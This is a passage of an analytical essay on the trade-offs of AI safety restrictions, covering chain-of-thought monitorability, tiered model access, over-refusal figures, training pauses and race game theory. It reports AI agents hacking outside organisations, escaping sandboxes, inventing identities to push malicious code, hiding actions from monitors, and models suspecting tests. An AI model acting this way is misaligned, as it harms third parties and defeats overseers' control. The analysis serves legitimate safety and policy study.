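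OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes such as different training data and grading, although the result looks like the exchange that Korbak and colleagues would allow. If Astra could have had these changes without the looping, its better behaviour doesn't justify the looping. The money the looping saves or the ability it adds would have to justify its risks.

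OpenAI's record on the second part of the restriction is harder to judge. The company disclosed that it had accidentally graded models' reasoning during some of their training, which implies that it normally tries not to. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. The incident shows that a developer can break such a rule unintentionally, so developers need to check for mistakes.

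Monitorability has continued to decline. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account that GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra's in some tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, which partly meets the position paper's request. But the tests restrict the design only if a bad enough result would make OpenAI change it.

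Three of the paper's co-authors, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, later worked on safety at OpenAI, which dismissed them around the start of October. Korbak believes this was because he had raised concerns about monitorability. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns and accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. In their open letter, they argue that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. This demands more than the 2025 paper did and is closer to strong precaution, although it would let companies adopt latent designs once they had another reliable way to supervise their models.

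### When the price is worth paying

The benefit of readable reasoning depends on how informative it is about what the model will do, which nobody can guarantee. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that after OpenAI's models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, their written reasoning was one of the few ways to find out what had happened. The reasoning helped people understand the attack afterwards but did not prevent it, and nobody has measured how much harm readable reasoning prevents.

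In an invented example, a company spends $500 million a year on computing for readable AI agents. Checking only the agents' actions would prevent 60% of the expected harm, and checking their reasoning as well would prevent 80%, so readability prevents an extra 20%. The table shows how large the expected yearly harm without any checks must be for readability to be worth its price. The last column assumes that the reasoning is only half as informative, so readability prevents an extra 10%.

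| Computing that a latent design would save | Yearly price of staying readable | Expected harm needed | If the reasoning is half as informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 million | $125 million | $250 million |
| 10% | $50 million | $250 million | $500 million |
| 50% | $250 million | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 90% | $450 million | $2.25 billion | $4.5 billion |

At today's apparent savings, a moderate danger could justify the restriction. If latent designs improve enough to save 90%, the danger would have to be many times greater. Besides raising bills, the restriction would then make some useful products unaffordable, because a company with a fixed budget could do only a tenth as much work as it could with the latent system. The table leaves out the value of those products, so its bottom rows are too favourable to the restriction.

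A larger loss of capability would also give companies more reason to abandon the restriction, especially if their competitors already had. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent it set. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications.

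One possible standard is a limit on total depth. Each extra loop may make little difference, so a company that judges loops one at a time could approve every one. In an experimental version of Inkling, going from one pass to three raised the length of task it could do without written reasoning from 16 to 37 seconds. Thinking Machines judged the written reasoning shorter but still readable. A depth limit would allow modest looping like this and still prevent companies from gradually replacing all written reasoning with unwritten reasoning. It would need regular review, because Pachocki and colleagues found that models can improve at unwritten reasoning without any change in depth.

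Better ways to inspect latent reasoning would weaken the case for limiting it. Ferreira and colleagues trained a simple program to detect from a model's internal numbers whether a hint had changed its answer. Across both tasks, this was the most consistently successful method they tried, and it worked for both written and latent reasoning. If it worked as well for dangerous behaviour in large models, readable reasoning would prevent little extra harm, and developers could stop giving up capability to preserve it. But a test of one harmless behaviour in a very small model is weak evidence that it would. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside investigators often lack.

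Developers may lose fairly little by waiting for such methods. Z.ai used further training to adapt an existing model to looping. A developer who keeps to readable designs for now could probably adapt its model later too, and would miss only the savings from looping until then.

A developer could also require readable reasoning only where the danger is greatest. Suppose agents with access to important systems account for a tenth of the company's computing but 80% of the expected harm. If a latent design would cut computing costs by 50%, keeping only these agents' reasoning readable costs $25 million a year, which is worthwhile once the total expected harm exceeds about $156 million. The threshold for keeping every agent's reasoning readable is $1.25 billion. If the latent design would save 90%, the threshold for the high-risk agents alone is still only about $281 million. The company might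 not need two separate models, since the experimental version of Inkling could already vary its number of loops.

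## Releasing one model at several levels of access

A developer can also vary a restriction by user. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a leading model to the public with some of its most dangerous functions blocked, and gave vetted organisations a version with fewer blocks. Most users keep nearly all the benefits, so the capability loss is much smaller than if the company withheld the model, as OpenAI later did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But this works only while the filters, vetting and security of the model's weights hold, and only until someone publishes a comparable model that anyone can download.

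### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Developers usually test models against capability thresholds to decide which ones need such restrictions. A risk threshold instead limits the probability and severity of the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British regulators consider a nuclear plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

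Estimates of AI risk are much less reliable than these. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how capable a model must be to exceed that limit, and test for that capability. In an invented example, a company decides that a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack, and expects 20 groups a year to try to misuse it. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by about 0.005 percentage points, and the capability threshold is the level of ability that would raise it by that amount. If safeguards would stop 19 of the 20 groups, the model could help the remaining group 20 times as much before the company reached its limit. Crossing a capability threshold therefore usually leads to safeguards rather than a ban on release.

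The figure of 20 groups is a guess. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, because of guesses like this. They observed in 2024 that companies mostly seemed to focus on whether a capability could cause great harm, and less on how likely that harm was. Giving too little weight to likelihood can make a threshold too strict if attackers are few or society is well defended. A company that sets each threshold separately may also accept far more risk from one capability than from another without noticing.

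### When tests cannot rule out danger

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its "AI Safety Level 3" safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it was unsure whether the model could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included better protection against theft of the model's weights and filters for a narrow range of questions about such weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI also took a precaution with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as "High" in biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

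Under this policy, a developer can avoid the safeguards only by showing that the model is below the threshold, so the burden of proof is the same as under strong precaution. The policy doesn't paralyse the developer, because the safeguards are mild enough that a false alarm does little damage. Suppose a model above the threshold would cause 1,000 units of harm, and filters would prevent 80% of it at a loss of 1 unit. The filters are worth having if there is more than a 0.125% chance that the model is above the threshold. Withholding the model would lose 60 units, so even if no filters were available, it would be worthwhile only if that chance were more than 6%. A 1% chance remaining after testing would therefore justify the filters but not withholding the model.

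OpenAI faced a similar question about Astra, an unreleased model, in August 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that the company could not rule out that Astra met its conditions for "Critical" cyber capability, and paused activities related to it. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

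OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reported that further tests had settled the question. Astra had found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, so OpenAI rated it Critical. The precaution had delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks, and the delay would have done about as much harm if the alarm had been false.

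### Who gets which version

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic also announced on 1 September, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that anyone may use Fable, including to find flaws in software. If a user asks Fable to write code that exploits a flaw, or to test a system by breaking into it, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Another model, Opus 5, answers questions about life sciences research.

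Mythos is for professionals whose work these limits would obstruct. They apply through either a cybersecurity programme or a life sciences programme. A biologist in the life sciences programme gets different biology safeguards, but all the other safeguards still apply, much as an agent under least privilege gets only the access its task requires. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says applicants are vetted because people could misuse the model's abilities to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons.

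By November, Anthropic had released version 5.2 of both models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes another level of access between the public and vetted versions. Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks whether they have fixed them. These customers get some of the model's defensive benefit but cannot ask it for whatever they like.

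OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical. According to Goryachev (2026), the public version declines advanced offensive work, such as writing code to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable, and business users can't use Astra until an administrator switches it on. OpenAI initially offered the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to security professionals through its Daybreak programme.

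OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers of its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security research. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* (2026) reports that members must verify their identity and make legal attestations. From September, OpenAI also required hardware security keys for individual accounts.

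On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that selected Red customers received it first and that the rest would follow within weeks. By default, customers' software can send requests to the model only from approved networks.

In November 2026, the levels of access were:

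| Product | Who may use it | Advanced cyber and biology work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The public | Older Claude models answer high-risk cyber requests and most biology research requests |
| Claude Security | Enterprise customers | Mythos 5.2 scans the customer's own code |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Fewer limits in the user's own field |
| GPT-6 Astra | The public | Refuses advanced cyber requests |
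| Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders | Fewer limits on defensive cyber work |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Authorised work on finding and exploiting flaws |

The companies' ratings are hard to compare. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released, yet places it in the lower risk category of its own framework. Mythos 5.2 later scored 76.3% on a cyber test on which GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but each company used different tasks. Goryachev cites the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who considers OpenAI's Critical rating largely a disclosure requirement and notes that OpenAI changed its testing methods between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Without a shared risk threshold, nobody can tell whether the two companies accept similar levels of risk.

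### What users lose

The best figures on wrongly refused requests come from Anthropic's work on constitutional classifiers, filters trained on written rules about what a model may help with. Its first paper, in January 2025, reported that the filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. By January 2026, an improved system refused 0.05% of ordinary requests and increased computing by about 1%.

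For a service that handles 10 million requests a day, this improvement would reduce wrongly refused requests from 38,000 to 5,000. If 100 of the day's requests are dangerous and the improved filter catches 95 of them, it blocks about 53 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Blocking that many is easily justified if the dangerous request would have helped someone make a nerve agent, but doubtful if it would have produced a single spam email.

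Fable's safeguards affect far more people because they cover broader subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, from the June launch of the previous version, says that the company had set the safeguards conservatively and that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes justified interventions as well as mistakes, so it is not comparable with the 0.05%.

Version 5.1 reduced cyber interventions by about 60% per session and made the filters act 85% less often on harmless medical and elementary biology questions. Version 5.2 then reduced cyber blocks by about another 60% and biology blocks by 40%, according to Help Net Security. If the two cyber reductions compound, about a sixth of the original interventions remain. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust in 5.2 as in 5.1. Part of the cyber reduction in 5.1 came from allowing Fable to look for software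 flaws, so it reflects a looser rule as well as a more accurate filter.

Users also lose less when a weaker model answers than when they get a refusal. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, the restricted model, Fable 5.1, scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The safeguards lowered the score by about five points, but Fable 5.1 still beat its public predecessor, Fable 5, which also had safeguards and scored 42.0%. For version 5.2, the gap on a test of scientific research was only 0.7 points.

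Those averages are a poor measure of the loss to people who most need the blocked functions. A life scientist without access to Mythos loses the model whose designs for target-binding proteins were usable nearly half the time, compared with a typical 10–15%. The older models that answer instead may be nearly as good at some tasks. On a later protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, 82.6%. But the public versions of Opus have safeguards, and at launch even qualified scientists outside the United States could not use Mythos 5.1.

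OpenAI measured how much capability security researchers lose at each level of access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August the public GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced security work. Daybreak Blue, which researchers must pass checks to use, raised this to 2%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, responded to 95%. Digital Trends' *AI agents are already breaking the rules in cyber tests* explains that Blue removed the filters around the model, but the model still refused because of its training.

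Users have complained about both companies' safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers "encountered persistent refusals" with its earlier model, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If dissatisfied users move to a model with weaker safeguards, the restriction prevents less harm and the company loses money.

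OpenAI also monitors all tool use by the public Astra model for unauthorised behaviour, at what it calls "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. It warns that the checks may pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to Astra, the task stops.

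### What the restrictions prevent

Nobody has measured how many attacks these restrictions prevent. The companies instead test how well the safeguards resist misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into harmful cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably favours Astra, because the prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of such tests came from programs instructed to defeat earlier models, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

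A refusal rate of 91.5% would give weak protection by itself. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore adds separate filters, and Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that the company considers high-risk. Anthropic asked outside organisations to test Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and reports no evidence of a critical weakness. Neither the refusal rate nor Anthropic's result shows how well a patient, well-funded attacker would do.

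The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 provides some independent evidence. It compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the second's, but they found weaknesses in every system they tested. Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to defeat will stop most casual misuse, which reduces expected harm even though they won't stop the most capable attackers.

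Restricting access also does little to stop an AI agent from misbehaving while it works for an honest user. Digital Trends describes 122 test runs in which the Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The Institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cyber filters, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But vetted users also work with fewer filters, and checking their identity would not prevent this kind of misbehavior.

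The newer models seem to stay within their limits more often. In Anthropic's tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its limits in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. However, Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, so its behaviour outside tests is harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tested the underlying model before its release, but the companies themselves produced almost all the figures for refusals, false alarms and staying within limits.

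### Vetting and stolen weights

The more people a company approves, the greater the chance that one of them misuses the model or loses control of an account. Suppose 5,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a serious misuse. The chance of at least one serious misuse is about 39% a year. If requiring hardware keys and approved networks reduced each person's chance to 1 in 100,000, the overall chance would fall to about 5%. These precautions barely inconvenience approved users, so they are a better first response than approving fewer defenders.

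A company can't rely on the model to vet users. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. Governments can also change who has access. US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored access for some US organisations after the government approved. A hospital or bank that depended on the model for its defences would have lost it through no fault of its own.

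Every level of access also depends on nobody stealing the weights. OpenAI encrypts the saved versions of Astra and limits who can access them. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works, because describing the security in detail would help thieves.

### How long the protection lasts

Even perfect security would protect people only until a comparable open-weight model appeared. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged behind the leading models by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to eight months in its December 2025 report. Both estimates concern general ability and predate Mythos 5.1 and Astra, so the lag in cybersecurity or biology may be different now.

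Suppose a set of filters prevents $80 million of expected harm a month and costs users $20 million. Over a lag of three months, the net benefit is $180 million, and over eight months it is $480 million. If every attacker then switched to the open model, the filters would prevent no harm but still cost users $20 million a month. Keeping them for another nine months would erase the gain from a three-month lag. In practice, the benefit would decline gradually because some attackers would not switch to the open model, which might need expensive hardware or more skill to run.

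The companies can influence the lag. Other developers can train a model on Claude's answers, which is called distillation, and then release the copied capabilities without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has therefore made its models harder to copy. Because anyone can use Fable, releasing it broadly may make its safeguards stop mattering sooner. A count of wrongly refused requests doesn't include this drawback of public access.

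How people use the lag also matters. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a restricted model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high-severity. It says they also developed working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a report that the Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. These results have had limited independent verification, but if they are roughly right, a lag of a few months could be enough for defenders to make popular software considerably safer.

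Many organisations lack the money or staff to use that time. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offers $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, which could reduce harm without loosening any filter. Defenders have less opportunity in biology, because they can't patch the human body's weaknesses like software, and new vaccines and treatments take much longer to reach people. In biology, a lag of a few months would mostly postpone the danger, so measures outside the model, such as checks on orders to chemical suppliers, matter more.

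Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the restrictions already put them at a disadvantage, The Vanguard USA reports, because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed while Daybreak Blue limits what defenders may do. They are right about any task that an open model can already do well, since blocking it in a commercial model slows defenders and hardly hinders attackers. But the limits can still prevent harm from the most difficult attacks, which only the leading models can carry out. A company could therefore check every few months which blocked tasks the best open models can do about as well as its own, and stop blocking those.

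## Pausing training and withholding a release

Access levels help only when the developer is willing to release the model to somebody. Several times in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted training or kept a finished model inside the company. Most of these decisions followed incidents in which AI agents had attacked outside organisations or got around their restrictions, and they delayed the companies' work by days or weeks. Critics object that a company falls behind by holding back, while its rivals create the same danger anyway.

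### What the developers gave up

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on which safeguards its models need. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports, which are milder measures because they describe dangers without requiring anyone to stop. The old pledge would have disadvantaged Anthropic most when its rivals were close behind, which is also when a pause by one company achieves least.

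In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using stolen login details and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI feared further escapes, so in August it paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The two-week pause covered the training that prepares models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company moved resources to safety at the same time. The public lost little, since OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

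Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises) for several weeks. Anthropic could therefore continue training in the safer environments.

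In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and then paused all other training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, during the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

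This decision has the best evidence of a benefit of any in 2026, because the escape routes were real and training would otherwise have continued with them open. It also ended in a milder measure, offline training, which may give a model less practice with live websites but still lets it learn. The repairs may be incomplete, though. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

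On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, and that OpenAI had planned to release it in October. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model.

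The problem was surprising because the previous version had done so well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model facing a very hard task would attack targets it wasn't permitted to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A good result for one version evidently doesn't show that the next will be safe.

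IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned October release. It scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If GPT-6.1 Astra's score and cost were between those of the other two models, customers lost at most about five points on that test, and some savings, for a few weeks.

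Withholding the model did not hold back capability for long either. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

Anthropic's was the only one of these pauses that did not follow an incident. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which would recover some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers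 moved from improving capabilities to safety work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. The delay was still in force in early December, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of the lead over Chinese models.

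Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days before the announcement. The wait is a mild restriction because staff can keep using the previous model and lose only the extra help the new one would have given.

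### Whether a rival would cause the same harm

The objection about rivals is weaker for some of these decisions than for others. When OpenAI's agents are breaking into other organisations, a pause at OpenAI stops those attacks whatever Google or Anthropic does. If customers switched to a rival's equally unreliable agent, only part of the harm would return. The objection is much stronger for superintelligence, since extinction would be just as bad whoever caused it.

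Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, examines that case with two hypothetical countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the resulting world order falls somewhere between one your country leads and one the rival leads.

Suppose a world that you lead is worth 100 to you, a shared one 70, a world the rival leads 40, and extinction 0. Assume that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the expected value of each choice.

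| | The rival holds back | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 63 | 16 |
| You rush | 50 | 33 |

If the rival rushes, rushing is better for you too, by 33 to 16. If the rival holds back, holding back is better, by 63 to 50. Rushing would then give you a better chance of leading the world, but the extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk outweigh that. If the rival faces the same figures, both countries can hold back without a treaty, because neither gains by switching alone.

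Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters do best by cooperating if they expect the others to cooperate too. Many people instead assume that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. Which game it is depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. With these values, if mutual restraint left a risk above 29%, a country would do better by rushing even if its rival held back. Both countries would still prefer mutual restraint to a race up to a risk of 53%, so between 29% and 53% they would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

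Even in the stag hunt, the choice to hold back depends on trust. With the original figures, holding back is the better choice only if you think the rival is more than 57% likely to hold back too. Carlsmith warns that a country that announces its rivals are bound to race may therefore cause the race. Some leaders may also not believe in the danger, and they would race anyway.

Restraint can even be the best response to a rival that rushes. Carlsmith suggests this could happen if each project adds its own danger. Suppose both countries end up building superintelligence, their chances of failure are independent, and one failure is enough to kill everyone. The chance of survival is then 50% times 40%, or 20%. Joining the race is worth 14, less than the 16 from staying out.

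### Why rivals may race anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the economist David Tan (2026), presents a more pessimistic model. Two rivals each decide whether to launch a powerful AI before the other. The winner takes a prize worth V. Launching costs I and succeeds safely with probability p. If a launch fails, both rivals lose D.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, p is 50% and D is 200. Launching is worth 50 − 100 − 10, or −60. Waiting while the rival launches is worth −100, because the rival's system is just as likely to fail and you have no chance of the prize. Launching is therefore better, even though its expected value is negative. Doubling D to 400 changes the values to −160 and −200, so launching is still better by 40. The size of D doesn't affect the choice because the expected loss from disaster is the same either way.

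In general, when the loser gets nothing, the two conditions are:

Launching beats letting the rival launch: V > I / p

Launching brings an expected gain: V > (I + (1 − p) × D) / p

Here the first threshold is 20 and the second is 220. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", and a larger disaster makes it wider. When D is 400, it extends from 20 to 420.

A country that thinks itself more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to launch, so in this situation fear of catastrophe speeds up the race. If the country believes that its rival's system has only a 40% chance of being safe, waiting is worth −120. Launching would be better even if the prize were worth nothing, because launching would then be worth −110.

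Tan and Carlsmith disagree less than they seem to. Tan's model covers a race that is already under way, so waiting always means letting the rival launch. If the rival would also wait, waiting would be worth 0 instead of −100, and nobody should choose to launch, which is worth −60. In Carlsmith's example too, you should normally rush if the rival does. They disagree about whether the US, China and the AI companies are already committed to racing, which can't be determined from either model.

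The AI market of 2026 doesn't fit Tan's assumption that the loser gets almost nothing, though the assumption may hold for superintelligence. OpenAI withheld a flagship model, and its business survived being a few weeks late. By OpenAI's own tests, its next model still beat Anthropic's leading public model on professional work.

Tan also predicts that limited disasters will not slow the race, because the reward for winning stays just as large. The events of 2026 partly fit this prediction. Both companies paused after incidents, but OpenAI's training pauses ended within weeks, and its next flagship was rated higher for self-improvement. Anthropic's November delay fits the prediction less well, because Anthropic gave up part of its lead when no incident had forced it to.

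### Proposals for slowing down together

Employees of AI companies called for slower progress in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his three proposed steps. Companies would accept outside evaluators who work inside them, democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace of AI together, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

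In his second essay, in November, Amodei called for laws because one company that ignored a voluntary rule could endanger everyone. Under his proposal, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, so a more capable model could go ahead if its safety had improved to match. According to Diario TI, he does not say where the thresholds should be. OpenAI's leaders responded a few hours later by proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

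Amodei still opposes a complete stop. KTVU quotes him as calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. His alternative resembles the kind of restraint Carlsmith recommends, which sets conditions for each new level of capability and lets developers continue once they meet them. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about getting such rules, but less so within one country, since governments exist partly to solve coordination problems. He expects international rules to be harder, because no comparable authority exists to enforce them and they might concentrate power.

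Anthropic says it wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that careful practices can succeed and other companies copy them. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Amodei accepts that a company can set a good example from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up more than six weeks of its lead without losing its influence on safety.

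President Trump opposes a slowdown, as the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* reported in September, and has said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole does not need to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model. That example supports leaving such decisions to each company when the danger comes from its own model, but not when another company would create the same danger anyway.

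Tan proposes changing the rewards of the race, for example by guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. In the example with a D of 200, a 40% share would raise the first threshold from 20 to 100. A share of about 48% would raise it to 420, the point at which a launch is worthwhile for the two sides together. Tan also proposes making developers deposit money before a launch and forfeit it if they launch without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to have the same effect, and Tan admits that nobody could pay that much when the risk is a global catastrophe. Smaller deposits could still discourage launches that risk a lesser disaster.

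Governments could also make losing the race less frightening. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They mainly want to prevent a rival from starting a war out of fear, but such a promise might also reduce the pressure to race. Suppose the promise raised the value that the rival places on a US-led world from 40 to 70, and on a shared world from 70 to 85. The rival would then be willing to hold back if it thought the chance of American restraint was above 29%, instead of above 57%.

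The promise would be hard to believe because, as Patell and Guest note, the United States might gain more by breaking it than any penalty could take away, and a later government might have different aims. They think the promise would be more convincing if the country made it difficult or impossible for itself to carry out such threats. Even a partly credible promise might be enough if the rival is unsure that the United States will gain such power at all.

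### When the loss is decisive for one developer

In an invented example, four similar companies are considering a pause. Each company that paused would lose 5 units in delayed benefits, and one that paused alone would lose another 15 because customers would move to its rivals. One company's pause would reduce expected harm by 8 units, while a pause by all four would reduce it by 100.

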